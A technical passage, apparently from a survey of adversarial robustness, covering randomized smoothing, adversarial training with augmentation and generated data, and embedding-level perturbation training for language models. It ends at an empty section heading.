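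The guarantee covers g but not f, even if f was trained on noise. A tiny region of errors right beside x barely lowers p, so g keeps a large radius even though an attacker can still fool f with a tiny change to x. If an engineer trains f on noise, measures p and then deploys f without the vote, the guarantee does not apply to the deployed model.

Training with noise still matters because it makes p large. The theorem holds for any f, even a network trained without noise, but such a network would misclassify most of the noisy copies. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one.

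### The order of the maximum and the average

Noise at prediction time puts an average inside the attacker's maximum. The attacker usually knows how the model draws its noise but not which noise it will draw next, and must therefore choose one change that works on average. For any loss,

max over δ of E over η of ℓ(x + δ + η, y) ≤ E over η of max over δ of ℓ(x + δ + η, y)

On the right, the attacker sees the noise first and picks a new δ for each draw. Suppose there are two equally likely draws and two possible attacks. Attack A causes a loss of 2 on the first draw and 0 on the second, and attack B does the reverse. An attacker who sees the draw always causes a loss of 2, while one who must choose before the draw causes an average loss of 1.

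This difference is a benefit of randomness, but it also makes it easy to overestimate how robust random models are. PGD needs a gradient, and the gradient for one noise draw leads to a perturbation fitted to that draw. The model then draws new noise and the attack fails, even if another perturbation would have worked on most draws.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) instead test randomised models with expectation over transformation. At every step, the attack samples the model's randomness many times, averages the gradients and moves in that direction. It therefore searches for a single change to the input that does damage on average over that randomness, which corresponds to the left side of the inequality.

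Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Their paper also lists warning signs, such as random search finding errors that a gradient attack misses. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) caution that a defence can show none of these signs and still owe its apparent robustness to poor gradients. They consider poor gradients the main source of robustness in many defences that inject noise into a network.

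A smoothing certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any attack. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on g's adversarial accuracy (apart from the one-in-a-thousand sampling errors), whereas a test with PGD or AutoAttack gives an upper bound.

### Adversarial training of the averaged classifier

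Since the attacker's target is g, adversarial training can use attacks on g. This is the idea of SmoothAdv, from Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Write F(x) for the probability that the base network gives to the correct label. SmoothAdv looks for the change, within an ℓ2 limit ε, that maximises

−log( E over η of F(x + δ + η) )

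The loss of the average prediction, −log E over η of F(x + δ + η), is never larger than the average of the losses, E over η of −log F(x + δ + η). Suppose one noise draw gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.0001. The average prediction is 0.45, with a loss of 0.80, while the average of the two losses is 4.66. If an attack lowers the 0.0001 to 0.000001, the average of the losses rises to 6.96, but the loss of the average prediction hardly changes. An attacker who maximizes the average of the losses can therefore spend the whole search making a bad draw worse, with almost no effect on the average prediction. Salman and colleagues note that Cohen and colleagues had tried that attack and found it ineffective.

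One training step of SmoothAdv works as follows:

1. Draw m noise vectors for the image.
2. Take T steps of PGD (or a similar attack) on the image, each time using the average prediction over the m noisy copies.
3. Add the same m noise vectors to the attacked image, and update the weights on these m copies with the original label.

The certification procedure is unchanged, so any improvement comes from a better base classifier. With T = 10 and m = 8, each image takes 88 forward and backward passes, compared with one in noise training.

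The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at six ℓ2 radii. Both rows are for 110-layer residual networks, and each entry is the best result among the models trained.

| Training of the base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | 29% | 18% |

SmoothAdv adds 11 to 16 points at every radius. Part of this gain could come from selection, because its search covered 640 combinations of settings, while the noise-only models varied mainly in σ. But with 10,000 test images, picking the highest-scoring of many similar models would probably add only a point or two.

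SmoothAdv's certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy the noise-only models kept under attack. The noise-only models were therefore easier to fool, and their lower certified accuracy didn't just reflect robustness that couldn't be proven. Training on the worst case still makes the guarantee from averaging at prediction time much larger.

The attack has to take the noise into account. Salman and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training of the base network, both alone and with noise added after the attack, and each version produced smaller certificates than SmoothAdv. This comparison used one noise vector (m = 1), so the loss of the average prediction was the same as the average loss. SmoothAdv's advantage over adding noise after the attack must therefore come from computing the attack on a noisy image, the kind the base network will have to classify. The ImageNet models also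 used a single noise vector and only one or two attack steps, yet certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%.

Using more noise vectors helped on CIFAR-10, and it matters even more for testing. With one vector, SmoothAdv's attack on a smoothed model was weaker than plain PGD on the base network. The attack grew stronger up to 128 vectors, and adding more made no noticeable difference. Another estimate of the gradient needs only the network's outputs on noisy copies. It is correct on average but produced weak attacks, and Salman and colleagues suspect that it varies too much from sample to sample.

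### Denoising before the vote

Larger certificates require more noise, which obscures the image. Removing the noise before classifying can ease this conflict. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by predicting clean images from noisy ones. For each vote, they add Gaussian noise to the image, run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image, and pass the estimate to a standard classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier f, so f can be the denoiser and the classifier together.

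The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, again with the best model at each radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise training | 49% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv | 56% | 38% | 28% | 20% |
| Diffusion denoising | 71.1% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

At radius 0.5, the denoising system also has 82.8% clean accuracy, compared with 67% for noise training. Its advantage disappears at large radii. Carlini and colleagues think that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image, and so gives the classifier a clear picture of the wrong thing. The usual many-step generation process made this worse, because each step adds new noise and more false detail. A later method that takes several steps without adding noise did better than a single step.

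In this system, the denoiser is trained on noise instead of the classifier, and it works better when trained on a range of noise levels. On CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.5, a standard classifier reached 60.1% when the images were first cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level. It reached 72.3% with a denoiser trained on the full range of levels and 16.2% with one trained only at σ = 0.25. The best noise for training a model may therefore differ from the noise expected later.

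The CIFAR-10 results are less one-sided than Carlini and colleagues' comparison suggests. Their best denoising system certified 79.3% at radius 0.25, and they list SmoothAdv with extra data at 74.9%, but Salman and colleagues report 81% for SmoothAdv with pre-training and unlabelled images. The SmoothAdv figures probably differ because Carlini and colleagues compared only models with σ of 0.25 or more, while Salman and colleagues also included σ = 0.12, which suits small radii.

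Each noise level has its own range of useful radii. In the ImageNet tests of diffusion denoising, which drew 10,000 copies, the system with σ = 0.25 certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 but none at 1.0, since even a unanimous vote reaches only 0.8. With σ = 1.0, it certified 13.1% at radius 3.0 but only 50.0% at 0.5. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) improved results at middle radii by combining diffusion denoising with base classifiers trained for smoothing and a second, local round of averaging. On ImageNet at radius 1.5, they report 53.0%, compared with 36.0% for the method they considered the previous best. The gain is still large compared with the earlier results of about 38% in the table above.

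Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 aims to avoid the trade-off or make it less severe. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each image. The original proof assumes that σ is fixed, but an attacker might change the image so that the system picks a different σ. The paper proves that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. To guarantee that, a second smoothed classifier picks σ and has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

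Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image, their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.6% higher in relative terms at radius 0.5 and 20.0% higher at 0.75. On ImageNet the reported gains were 8.6% at 0.5 and 17.1% at 1.0. Choosing σ increased the computation for each prediction by about 60%.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the weakness at large radii. The denoiser's mistakes produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on, so the method trains the classifier to handle them. On MNIST, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. To reduce the computation that sampling requires, RRISE trains a network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates its predictions so that the resulting radii hold with high probability.

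Some certificates don't require noise. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L · r. If the correct label's score is at least 2 higher than every other score, and the difference between it and each other score has L = 1, no change shorter than 2 can alter the prediction. The certificate therefore requires only one forward pass, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes in a review of ten years of Lipschitz networks, whereas smoothing takes 100,000. It also applies to the network itself and involves no vote or sampling error.

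It is hard to build an accurate network with a small known L, and for years these methods did poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them to more than a billion parameters and reports beating prior work on ImageNet by 3% at radius 36/255 and by 8% at radius 1, which is usually associated with smoothing.

### Why smoothing is weak against ℓ∞ changes

These radii are all ℓ2 lengths, but the standard test for adversarial training allows every pixel value to change by up to 8/255. A change of ε in each of d values has ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d.

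Converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ still gives useful results at small limits. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, and this beat the certified ℓ∞ defences of the time. The usual 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and SmoothAdv certifies 24% accuracy at 1.75. A different network, trained with PGD and tested in PRBench, kept 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but this figure is an upper limit on its robust accuracy and is not certified.

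On ImageNet, covering changes of even 4/255 in each pixel value requires a certified L2 radius of about 6.1. SmoothAdv certified 17% of images at a radius of 3.5. Reaching 6.1 with 100,000 noisy copies of each image would need σ of at least 1.6, and noise training had already reduced clean accuracy to 44% at σ = 1.0.

Dividing by √d can fail to count most of a model's robustness. The conversion is exact for the 10,000-feature classifier with equal weights, where an input with a margin of 3 has an ℓ2 radius of 3 and the smallest ℓ∞ change that causes an error is 3/√10,000 = 0.03. If the classifier instead puts a weight of 1 on a single feature, the smallest such change is 3, but the conversion still guarantees only 0.03. The vote share is the same for both classifiers, so a method that uses only the vote share can't guarantee more than 0.03 for either.

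Other noise distributions don't solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that for a wide class of distributions with independent values, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2. For ℓ∞ that is 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise. Uniform noise over an ℓ∞ box has a worse limit of 1/d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for every smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise.

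This matters less if σ can grow with the size of the image. Cohen and colleagues argue that it can, because a high-resolution image remains recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels, for instance, cuts the noise by a factor of four. If σ grew with √d, the ℓ∞ radius would not shrink. The growth of the noise also matters for a bound in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which limits even the ℓ2 radius to 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that length grows with √d, so the limit stays near 5σ.

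In practice, researchers use a similar range of σ, from 0.25 to 1.0, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many values. ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes, and telling them apart may depend on fine detail that averaging removes. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites a proof by Blum and colleagues that certifying high-dimensional images can require so much noise that the classifier becomes trivial.

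That paper suggests avoiding these limits by dropping the assumption that only the vote share is known. For example, also measuring how the vote share changes as the input moves allows a larger radius. However, the extra information can be slow to compute. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, one such method, which computes many statistics of the base classifier's behaviour under noise, runs 100 times slower than standard certification.

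## Using random augmentation and adversarial training together

Adversarial training of image classifiers normally includes random augmentation as well, such as the crops and flips that Mądry and colleagues used. Write t for a random transformation and T for the distribution it comes from. The combined objective is then:

minimise over θ the quantity E[ E over t ∼ T of max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(t(x) + δ, y) ]

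The average runs over transformations of the image, and the maximum runs over small changes to the transformed image. With random crops and PGD, one training step on CIFAR-10 works as follows:

1. Pad the 32 × 32 image with four extra pixels on each side, and cut out a random 32 × 32 square.
2. Keep that crop fixed and take several PGD steps from it, returning to within 8/255 of the crop after each step.
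3. Update the weights on the attacked crop, with the original label.

Only 81 crops are possible, so random draws cover nearly all of them in a few hundred passes through the data. But they can't cover all the possible pixel changes, so those need a search.

The order of the first two steps matters because an attacker starts from the image that the network will classify. If the attack came before the crop, a crop shifted by four pixels in both directions would keep only 28 × 28 of the original pixels, and nearly a quarter of the image would be padding that the attack never changed. Raising the contrast by 25% after the attack would turn a change of 8/255 into 10/255, which is outside the limit, and lowering it by 25% would leave only 6/255.

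Putting the maximum outside the average over t would suit a model that randomly transforms its input at prediction time, such as a smoothed classifier. An ordinary classifier doesn't, so it has to train against the stronger attacker, who knows the crop.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training with FGSM takes only 2 forward and backward passes per weight update, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD, but it is unreliable. It typically fails through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack used in training. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) credits the discovery of this failure to Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020).

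In de Jorge and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a small residual network trained with FGSM at ε = 6/255 had 56.33% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, but training at ε = 8/255 reduced this to 0.0%. The drop did not show up in clean accuracy, which was 85.58% at ε = 6/255 and 86.41% at ε = 8/255.

The training loss doesn't reveal the collapse either. After the collapse, the loss surface has a sharp peak along the FGSM direction, close to the clean image. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the image, 3.0 halfway to the perturbation limit and 0.2 at the limit. FGSM jumps straight to the limit, so training records a loss of 0.2 and barely corrects the network. PGD takes smaller steps and can stop near the peak. Anyone using one-step training should therefore test the network with PGD during training.

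Wong and colleagues' remedy, RS-FGSM, starts at a random point in the ℓ∞ box, takes one step of 1.25ε, and clips the result back to the box. This works with ε at 8/255 but fails at 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then proposed GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each image. It prevents the collapse at larger limits, but training takes about three times as much computation as with FGSM.

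### Noise as augmentation instead of a random start

De Jorge and colleagues found a cheaper remedy by treating the noise as data augmentation, separate from the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, has three steps:

1. Draw noise η with each entry uniform between −k and k, where k is normally 2ε, and add it to the image.
2. Take one FGSM step of size ε from the noisy image.
3. Train on the result without clipping it back to the box around the clean image.

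This is the combined objective with added noise as the transformation t and FGSM approximating the maximum. Unlike in RS-FGSM, the noise can be larger than ε, and the attack can then perturb the noisy image by up to the full ε.

Clipping can remove most of the attack's step. For example, with ε = 8 (in units of 1/255), if RS-FGSM draws noise of +6 for a pixel and the gradient is positive, the step of 10 takes the perturbation to +16. Clipping then returns it to +8, so the attack contributes only 2. N-FGSM doesn't clip, so if it draws +12, its step takes the perturbation to +20 and the attack contributes its full 8. Clipping makes the training examples more like random noise, and the loss of robustness was larger with stronger noise.

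The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD for networks trained and tested at the same limit, averaged over three runs. PGD-2 and PGD-10 are PGD training with two and ten steps.

| Training | Passes per update | Clean accuracy at 8/255 | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 12/255 | PGD at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 86.41% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RS-FGSM | 2 | 84.05% | 46.08% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
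| N-FGSM | 2 | 80.58% | 48.12% | 36.43% | 27.67% |
| GradAlign | about 6 | 81.90% | 48.14% | 34.51% | 26.64% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 81.41% | 49.58% | 38.13% | 9.6% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 80.71% | 51.33% | 39.93% | 32.22% |

N-FGSM matches GradAlign's robustness with a third of the compute. Ten-step PGD (PGD-10) is still more robust than N-FGSM, by 3.2 points at 8/255 and 4.6 at 16/255. De Jorge and colleagues say PGD-10 takes ten times as much compute as N-FGSM, but that figure covers only the attack. With the weight update included, PGD-10 takes 5.5 times as much, a ratio of 11 to 2.

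N-FGSM kept 44.36% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so its robustness is not an artefact of testing with PGD. On ImageNet, it had a small advantage over RS-FGSM, which uses a random start. Under PGD at 6/255, N-FGSM kept 17.12% accuracy and RS-FGSM kept 16.49%, while plain FGSM fell to 0.08%.

The method needs both the noise and the FGSM step. Larger FGSM steps without noise still gave zero accuracy under PGD, and noise without the FGSM step protected only against very small attacks. The noise and the step size also have to increase together. With the noise at k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε caused the collapse.

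It's less clear why the noise helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that a random start works by shortening the final perturbation, which keeps it in a region where the loss is nearly linear. N-FGSM contradicts this, because its perturbations are longer, with a typical ℓ2 length of 2.66 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 1.74 for FGSM and 1.54 for RS-FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues suggest instead that strong noise smooths the loss surface, in line with Bishop's result that training with noise penalises steep slopes. A smoother surface would keep the one-step attack accurate. Their plots of the loss surface fit this explanation but can't show whether the smoothness prevents the collapse or is just found in models that don't collapse.

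N-FGSM may only postpone the collapse to larger perturbation limits. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0.00% on CIFAR-100 at 32/255, while ten-step PGD training kept 4.13%. Few people would need a limit that large, and even PGD training is nearly useless there.

### Robust overfitting

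Training with strong attacks doesn't prevent a second problem, robust overfitting. Adversarial accuracy on the test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls, while adversarial accuracy on the training images keeps rising. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this pattern in a network trained with ten-step PGD. Clean accuracy usually keeps improving on both sets, so tracking it again doesn't reveal the problem.

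N-FGSM has the same problem in long training runs. De Jorge and colleagues found that accuracy under PGD fell gradually from 48.48% at the best point of a long run to 36.56% at the end, while clean accuracy rose from 80.8% to 83.18%. In robust overfitting, unlike catastrophic overfitting, the attack used in training still finds the harmful changes, but what the network learns from the training images no longer carries over to new ones, which is the kind of gap that PRBench measured.

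The standard remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training that performed best on a separate validation set. Adding training images also works. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that robust overfitting disappeared with 500,000 extra images labelled by a classifier.

### Why augmentation seemed not to help

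Three papers from 2020 found that augmentation didn't help with robust overfitting, although it makes new images from old ones and so ought to help if extra images cure the problem. In one, Rice, Wong and Kolter tried Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, and MixUp, which blends two images and their labels. Both slowed the late decline in robust accuracy, but neither beat ordinary adversarial training with early stopping.

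Those negative results concerned augmentation added to the usual padding and cropping. Cropping itself helps a lot, raising the adversarial accuracy of Rebuffi and colleagues' network from 42.27% without any augmentation to 53.66%.

They found that stronger augmentation also helps when it is joined with weight averaging. This keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

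θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Training continues on θ, but the finished classifier uses θ′. With τ = 0.999, θ′ is roughly an average of θ over the last thousand steps, or about ten passes through the training images in these experiments.

The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a WideResNet-28-10, a wide residual network with 36 million weights. The test combined parts of AutoAttack with another strong attack.

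| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random crops | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

Without averaging, CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, looks slightly worse than cropping, as the earlier papers had reported, but with averaging it is three points better. The gain was at least 2.9 points for each of the four wide residual networks tested, and the largest network reached 60.07% accuracy under attack, the best result at the time without extra data. Each setting had only two training runs, so the consistent gain across networks is better evidence than any single figure. Smaller networks gained less and lost more clean accuracy. A ResNet-18 gained 1.76 points under attack and lost 2.55 points of clean accuracy.

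Rebuffi and colleagues explain the result by comparing weight averaging to an ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. With CutMix, adversarial accuracy stays level late in training while the errors keep changing. Three snapshots from one run each made, on average, 888 errors in 10,000 examples that neither of the others made. With random crops, later snapshots get worse, so a longer average includes more bad ones. Raising τ, which lengthens the average, always helped CutMix, but with cropping it reduced accuracy beyond 0.9925.

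Actual ensembles support this. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks added 3.82 points, compared with 1.25 for two networks trained on crops. The argument for extending this to averaging weights is weaker. Averaging weights is equivalent to averaging predictions if the output is a linear function of the weights, and Rebuffi and colleagues appeal to the local linearity of adversarially trained networks. But one of the papers they cite for this, *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, is about linearity in the input rather than the weights.

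The choice of augmentation matters too. CutMix and Cutout worked best with large patches, 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. MixUp worked best when it barely changed the image, and even then gained less than a point. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that robust networks depend on fine local detail, which CutMix and Cutout preserve but MixUp destroys by blending images.

### The reassessment of augmentation

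In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) object that nearly all such results come from combining a new augmentation with classical ones, so they may overstate the new one's effect. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each augmentation alone and together with classical crops, flips, rotations and colour changes. They also varied the share of augmented images from 10% to 100%.

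Used alone, MixUp and CutMix made the networks clearly easier to attack than no augmentation did, and more so as the share of augmented images grew. Classical augmentation made them harder to attack. Combining a new method with the classical ones still made the networks harder to attack than no augmentation did, but in the study's summary only the combination with Cutout did as well as the classical set alone.

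This is compatible with the CutMix result because the two experiments tested different things. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues describe no adversarial training, so their networks minimised only an average loss. They chose a limit of 1/255 for their main ℓ∞ attack because it was just large enough to reveal differences. At 8/255, every CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than 99% of the attacked images, whatever its augmentation. Their criticism holds for claims that CutMix or MixUp makes a normally trained network robust, but it doesn't settle whether CutMix without crops would help an adversarially trained one.

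They also propose a measure that takes less computation, decision-function roughness, the share of random changes of a fixed length that alter the prediction. They argue that in high dimensions it approximates the probability that *some* change within the limit alters the prediction, because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. This confuses the average with the maximum, since a random point near the surface is still random. On CIFAR-10 the roughness was at most about 1%, while small attacks fooled the same networks on more than half of the images. The two measures still rose and fell together, as Ford and colleagues' work on errors in noise would suggest.

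### Generated training images

A generative model can add much more variety than crops and patches. Researchers train it on the original images, sample millions of new ones, and use them in adversarial training like any others. In 2021, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, by Rebuffi and colleagues, used 1 million images from diffusion models and other generators, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, by Gowal and colleagues, used 100 million. In 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used 20 to 50 million from a newer generator. RobustBench records the results.

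These papers share two network designs, which makes their adversarial accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 easier to compare:

| Added images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (CutMix and weight averaging) | 57.50% | 60.07% |
| 1 million, 2021 | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million, 2021 | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 million (smaller network) or 50 million (larger), 2023 | 67.31% | 70.69% |

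The newer generator gave better results with fewer images, so quality seems to matter more than quantity, although other training details may also have changed. The gain is about as large on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class. RobustBench lists 42.66% on that dataset for the larger network with 50 million generated images, compared with 32.43% for the same design with CutMix.

The best CIFAR-10 result on the leaderboard is 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% clean accuracy. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), which used a still larger network and 300 million generated images. The model from Mądry and colleagues scores almost 30 points lower on the same leaderboard.

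Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, instead names MeanSparse as the most robust model, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse modifies the activations of Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network. According to RobustBench, a stronger attack reduces MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the original network. All 98 models that Bunzel counted for this limit date from 2024 or earlier, so the public record had not improved in two years.

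The ten most robust of these models also average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best standard classifier Bunzel found. Part of that gap exists because the best standard classifiers use different network architectures.

Generated images alone do not provide this robustness. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues replaced up to 100% of the training images with samples from a diffusion model, and their ResNet-18 still failed on practically every image under attack at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues combined 100 million generated images with adversarial training, and a network of similar size reached 58.50% robust accuracy. The resistance to attack comes from the inner maximum in adversarial training, while the extra images add variety that helps the robustness carry over to new images.

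### Adversarial examples for clean accuracy

The two can also be combined to improve clean accuracy, with attacks serving as an extra form of augmentation. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, a method of this kind. It trains on the clean and adversarial losses together, as Goodfellow and colleagues did on MNIST, but such a mixture tends to lower clean accuracy on larger datasets.

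Xie and colleagues suspected that this happens because clean and attacked images have different statistics inside the network, and a shared batch normalisation layer can't fit both well. AdvProp therefore gives the attacked images their own batch normalisation layers and shares all the other weights. The finished classifier drops the layers for attacked images. With this change, adversarial examples raised clean accuracy on ImageNet, and larger networks benefited more.

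## The same choice in language models, internal activations and weights

AdvProp uses attacks to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and adversarial training of text models began with a similar aim. Text is discrete, so researchers can't change a word by 0.03 as they can a pixel value. Instead, they perturb the numbers that represent the text inside the model. They still choose between the average perturbation and the worst one, but fair comparisons are rarer than for images, and many measure something other than resistance to attack.

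### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers. The rest of the model computes with these numbers, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them. Training then works as it does on images, except that the random or adversarial change δ applies to the embeddings instead of the pixels.

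Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used this method with an ℓ2 limit on δ. A network could learn larger embeddings, which would make a perturbation of limited size matter less, so they rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance. They proposed the method only to improve accuracy, not as a defence, because the perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any real word and an attacker normally can't edit embeddings.

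The same procedure works deeper in the network. Let f be the early layers, which turn the input into internal activations, and g the remaining layers. The two objectives are then:

- Random latent perturbation: minimise over θ the quantity E[ E over δ ∼ P of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]
- Latent adversarial training: minimise over θ the quantity E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

In a transformer, δ is usually added to the residual stream, the vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. PGD works the same way here as on pixels, and each search step only has to run g.

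The limit on δ is harder to choose for activations than for images. People can judge a change of 8/255 to a pixel by looking at the image, but they have no similar way to judge a change of length 6 to an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a limit of 6 for latent adversarial training, with 16 PGD steps and perturbations at the embeddings and three later layers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, acknowledge that they know of no principled way to choose the size.

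### Embedding noise and embedding attacks in 2026

In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) compared a one-step attack on embeddings, FGSM with ε = 0.0001, with NEFTune, which adds uniform random noise to the embeddings. They fine-tuned language models on small datasets, mostly with methods such as LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

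The first table gives accuracy on BLESS, a task of identifying how two words are related, after training on 1,000 examples. The test inputs either were clean or contained typing errors.

| Training | Clean | Deleted character | Swapped characters | Doubled character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 89.81% | 60.67% | 56.82% | 68.51% |
| Random embedding noise | 89.08% | 61.19% | 57.22% | 69.42% |
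| FGSM on embeddings | 89.83% | 60.84% | 57.22% | 68.66% |
| FGSM and chosen character edits | 89.61% | 65.14% | 62.80% | 72.54% |

On typing errors, FGSM did no better than random noise, and neither was much better than training without perturbations. The differences among the first three rows are small compared with the variation between runs. Cohen, Simai and Shaham explain that a typing error often lies outside the box around the original embeddings. Deleting a letter from "card", for example, turns one familiar token into two rare ones.

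The attack did better on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. With 500 training examples, the share of exactly correct answers was 55.0% without perturbations, 55.0% with random noise and 57.8% with FGSM. With a word deleted from the test input, the scores were 49.3%, 48.9% and 51.7%. They also report that FGSM beat both alternatives by 3 to 8 points on Banking77, a set of customer-service questions, when the test sentences had a single edit.

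These results are weak evidence about the choice between average and maximum, because Cohen, Simai and Shaham don't state the size of the random noise. With FGSM, accuracy depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. On 1,000 Banking77 examples, it was 72.9% at ε = 0.0001 but only 63.0% at ε = 0.001, compared with 66.4% without perturbations. The random noise may have done poorly because it was too large or too small, rather than because its direction was random. The researchers also used this dataset to choose ε and report the best score as a main result, so the gain from FGSM may be somewhat overstated.

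The gains also depend on how much of the model is trained. In a low-data test on Banking77, FGSM raised accuracy by an average of 19.6 points with LoRA but by 0.9 points when all the weights were trained. Cohen, Simai and Shaham suggest that training few weights focuses the adversarial signal. Alternatively, the LoRA baseline may not have finished learning, and the higher losses under FGSM may have sped up training.

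The last row of the table adds attacks on the text itself. For each example, the method picks a type of character edit at random, tries it at every position and keeps the edit with the largest increase in loss, as estimated from the gradient. This gained four to six points on typing errors, but the table has no row for training on edits at random positions. In a 15-character input, a random edit would hit the worst position about once in 15 tries, so much of the gain may come from training on typing errors at all.

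A version for text generation also lacks this control. GPT-5.2 writes five or ten altered versions of each training example, and the model trains on the one with the highest loss. With Qwen-2.5-7B and 200 SQuAD examples, this raised the share of exact answers on clean questions from 58.0% to 72.8%, while random embedding noise raised it to 58.1%. But the two methods differ in both the kind of perturbation and how it is chosen. Training on a randomly chosen version would separate these effects, as comparing random and worst-of-10 rotations did for images.

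Older adversarial methods for embeddings did not consistently outperform noise in these generation tests. On TweetQA, which asks questions about tweets, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 69.3 with NEFTune's noise, 76.6 with an adversarial method called FreeLB and 66.7 with another called SMART. On SQuAD, a smaller Llama model did better with NEFTune (59.7%) than with FreeLB (57.0%) or SMART (52.6%).

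### Virtual adversarial training and its random control

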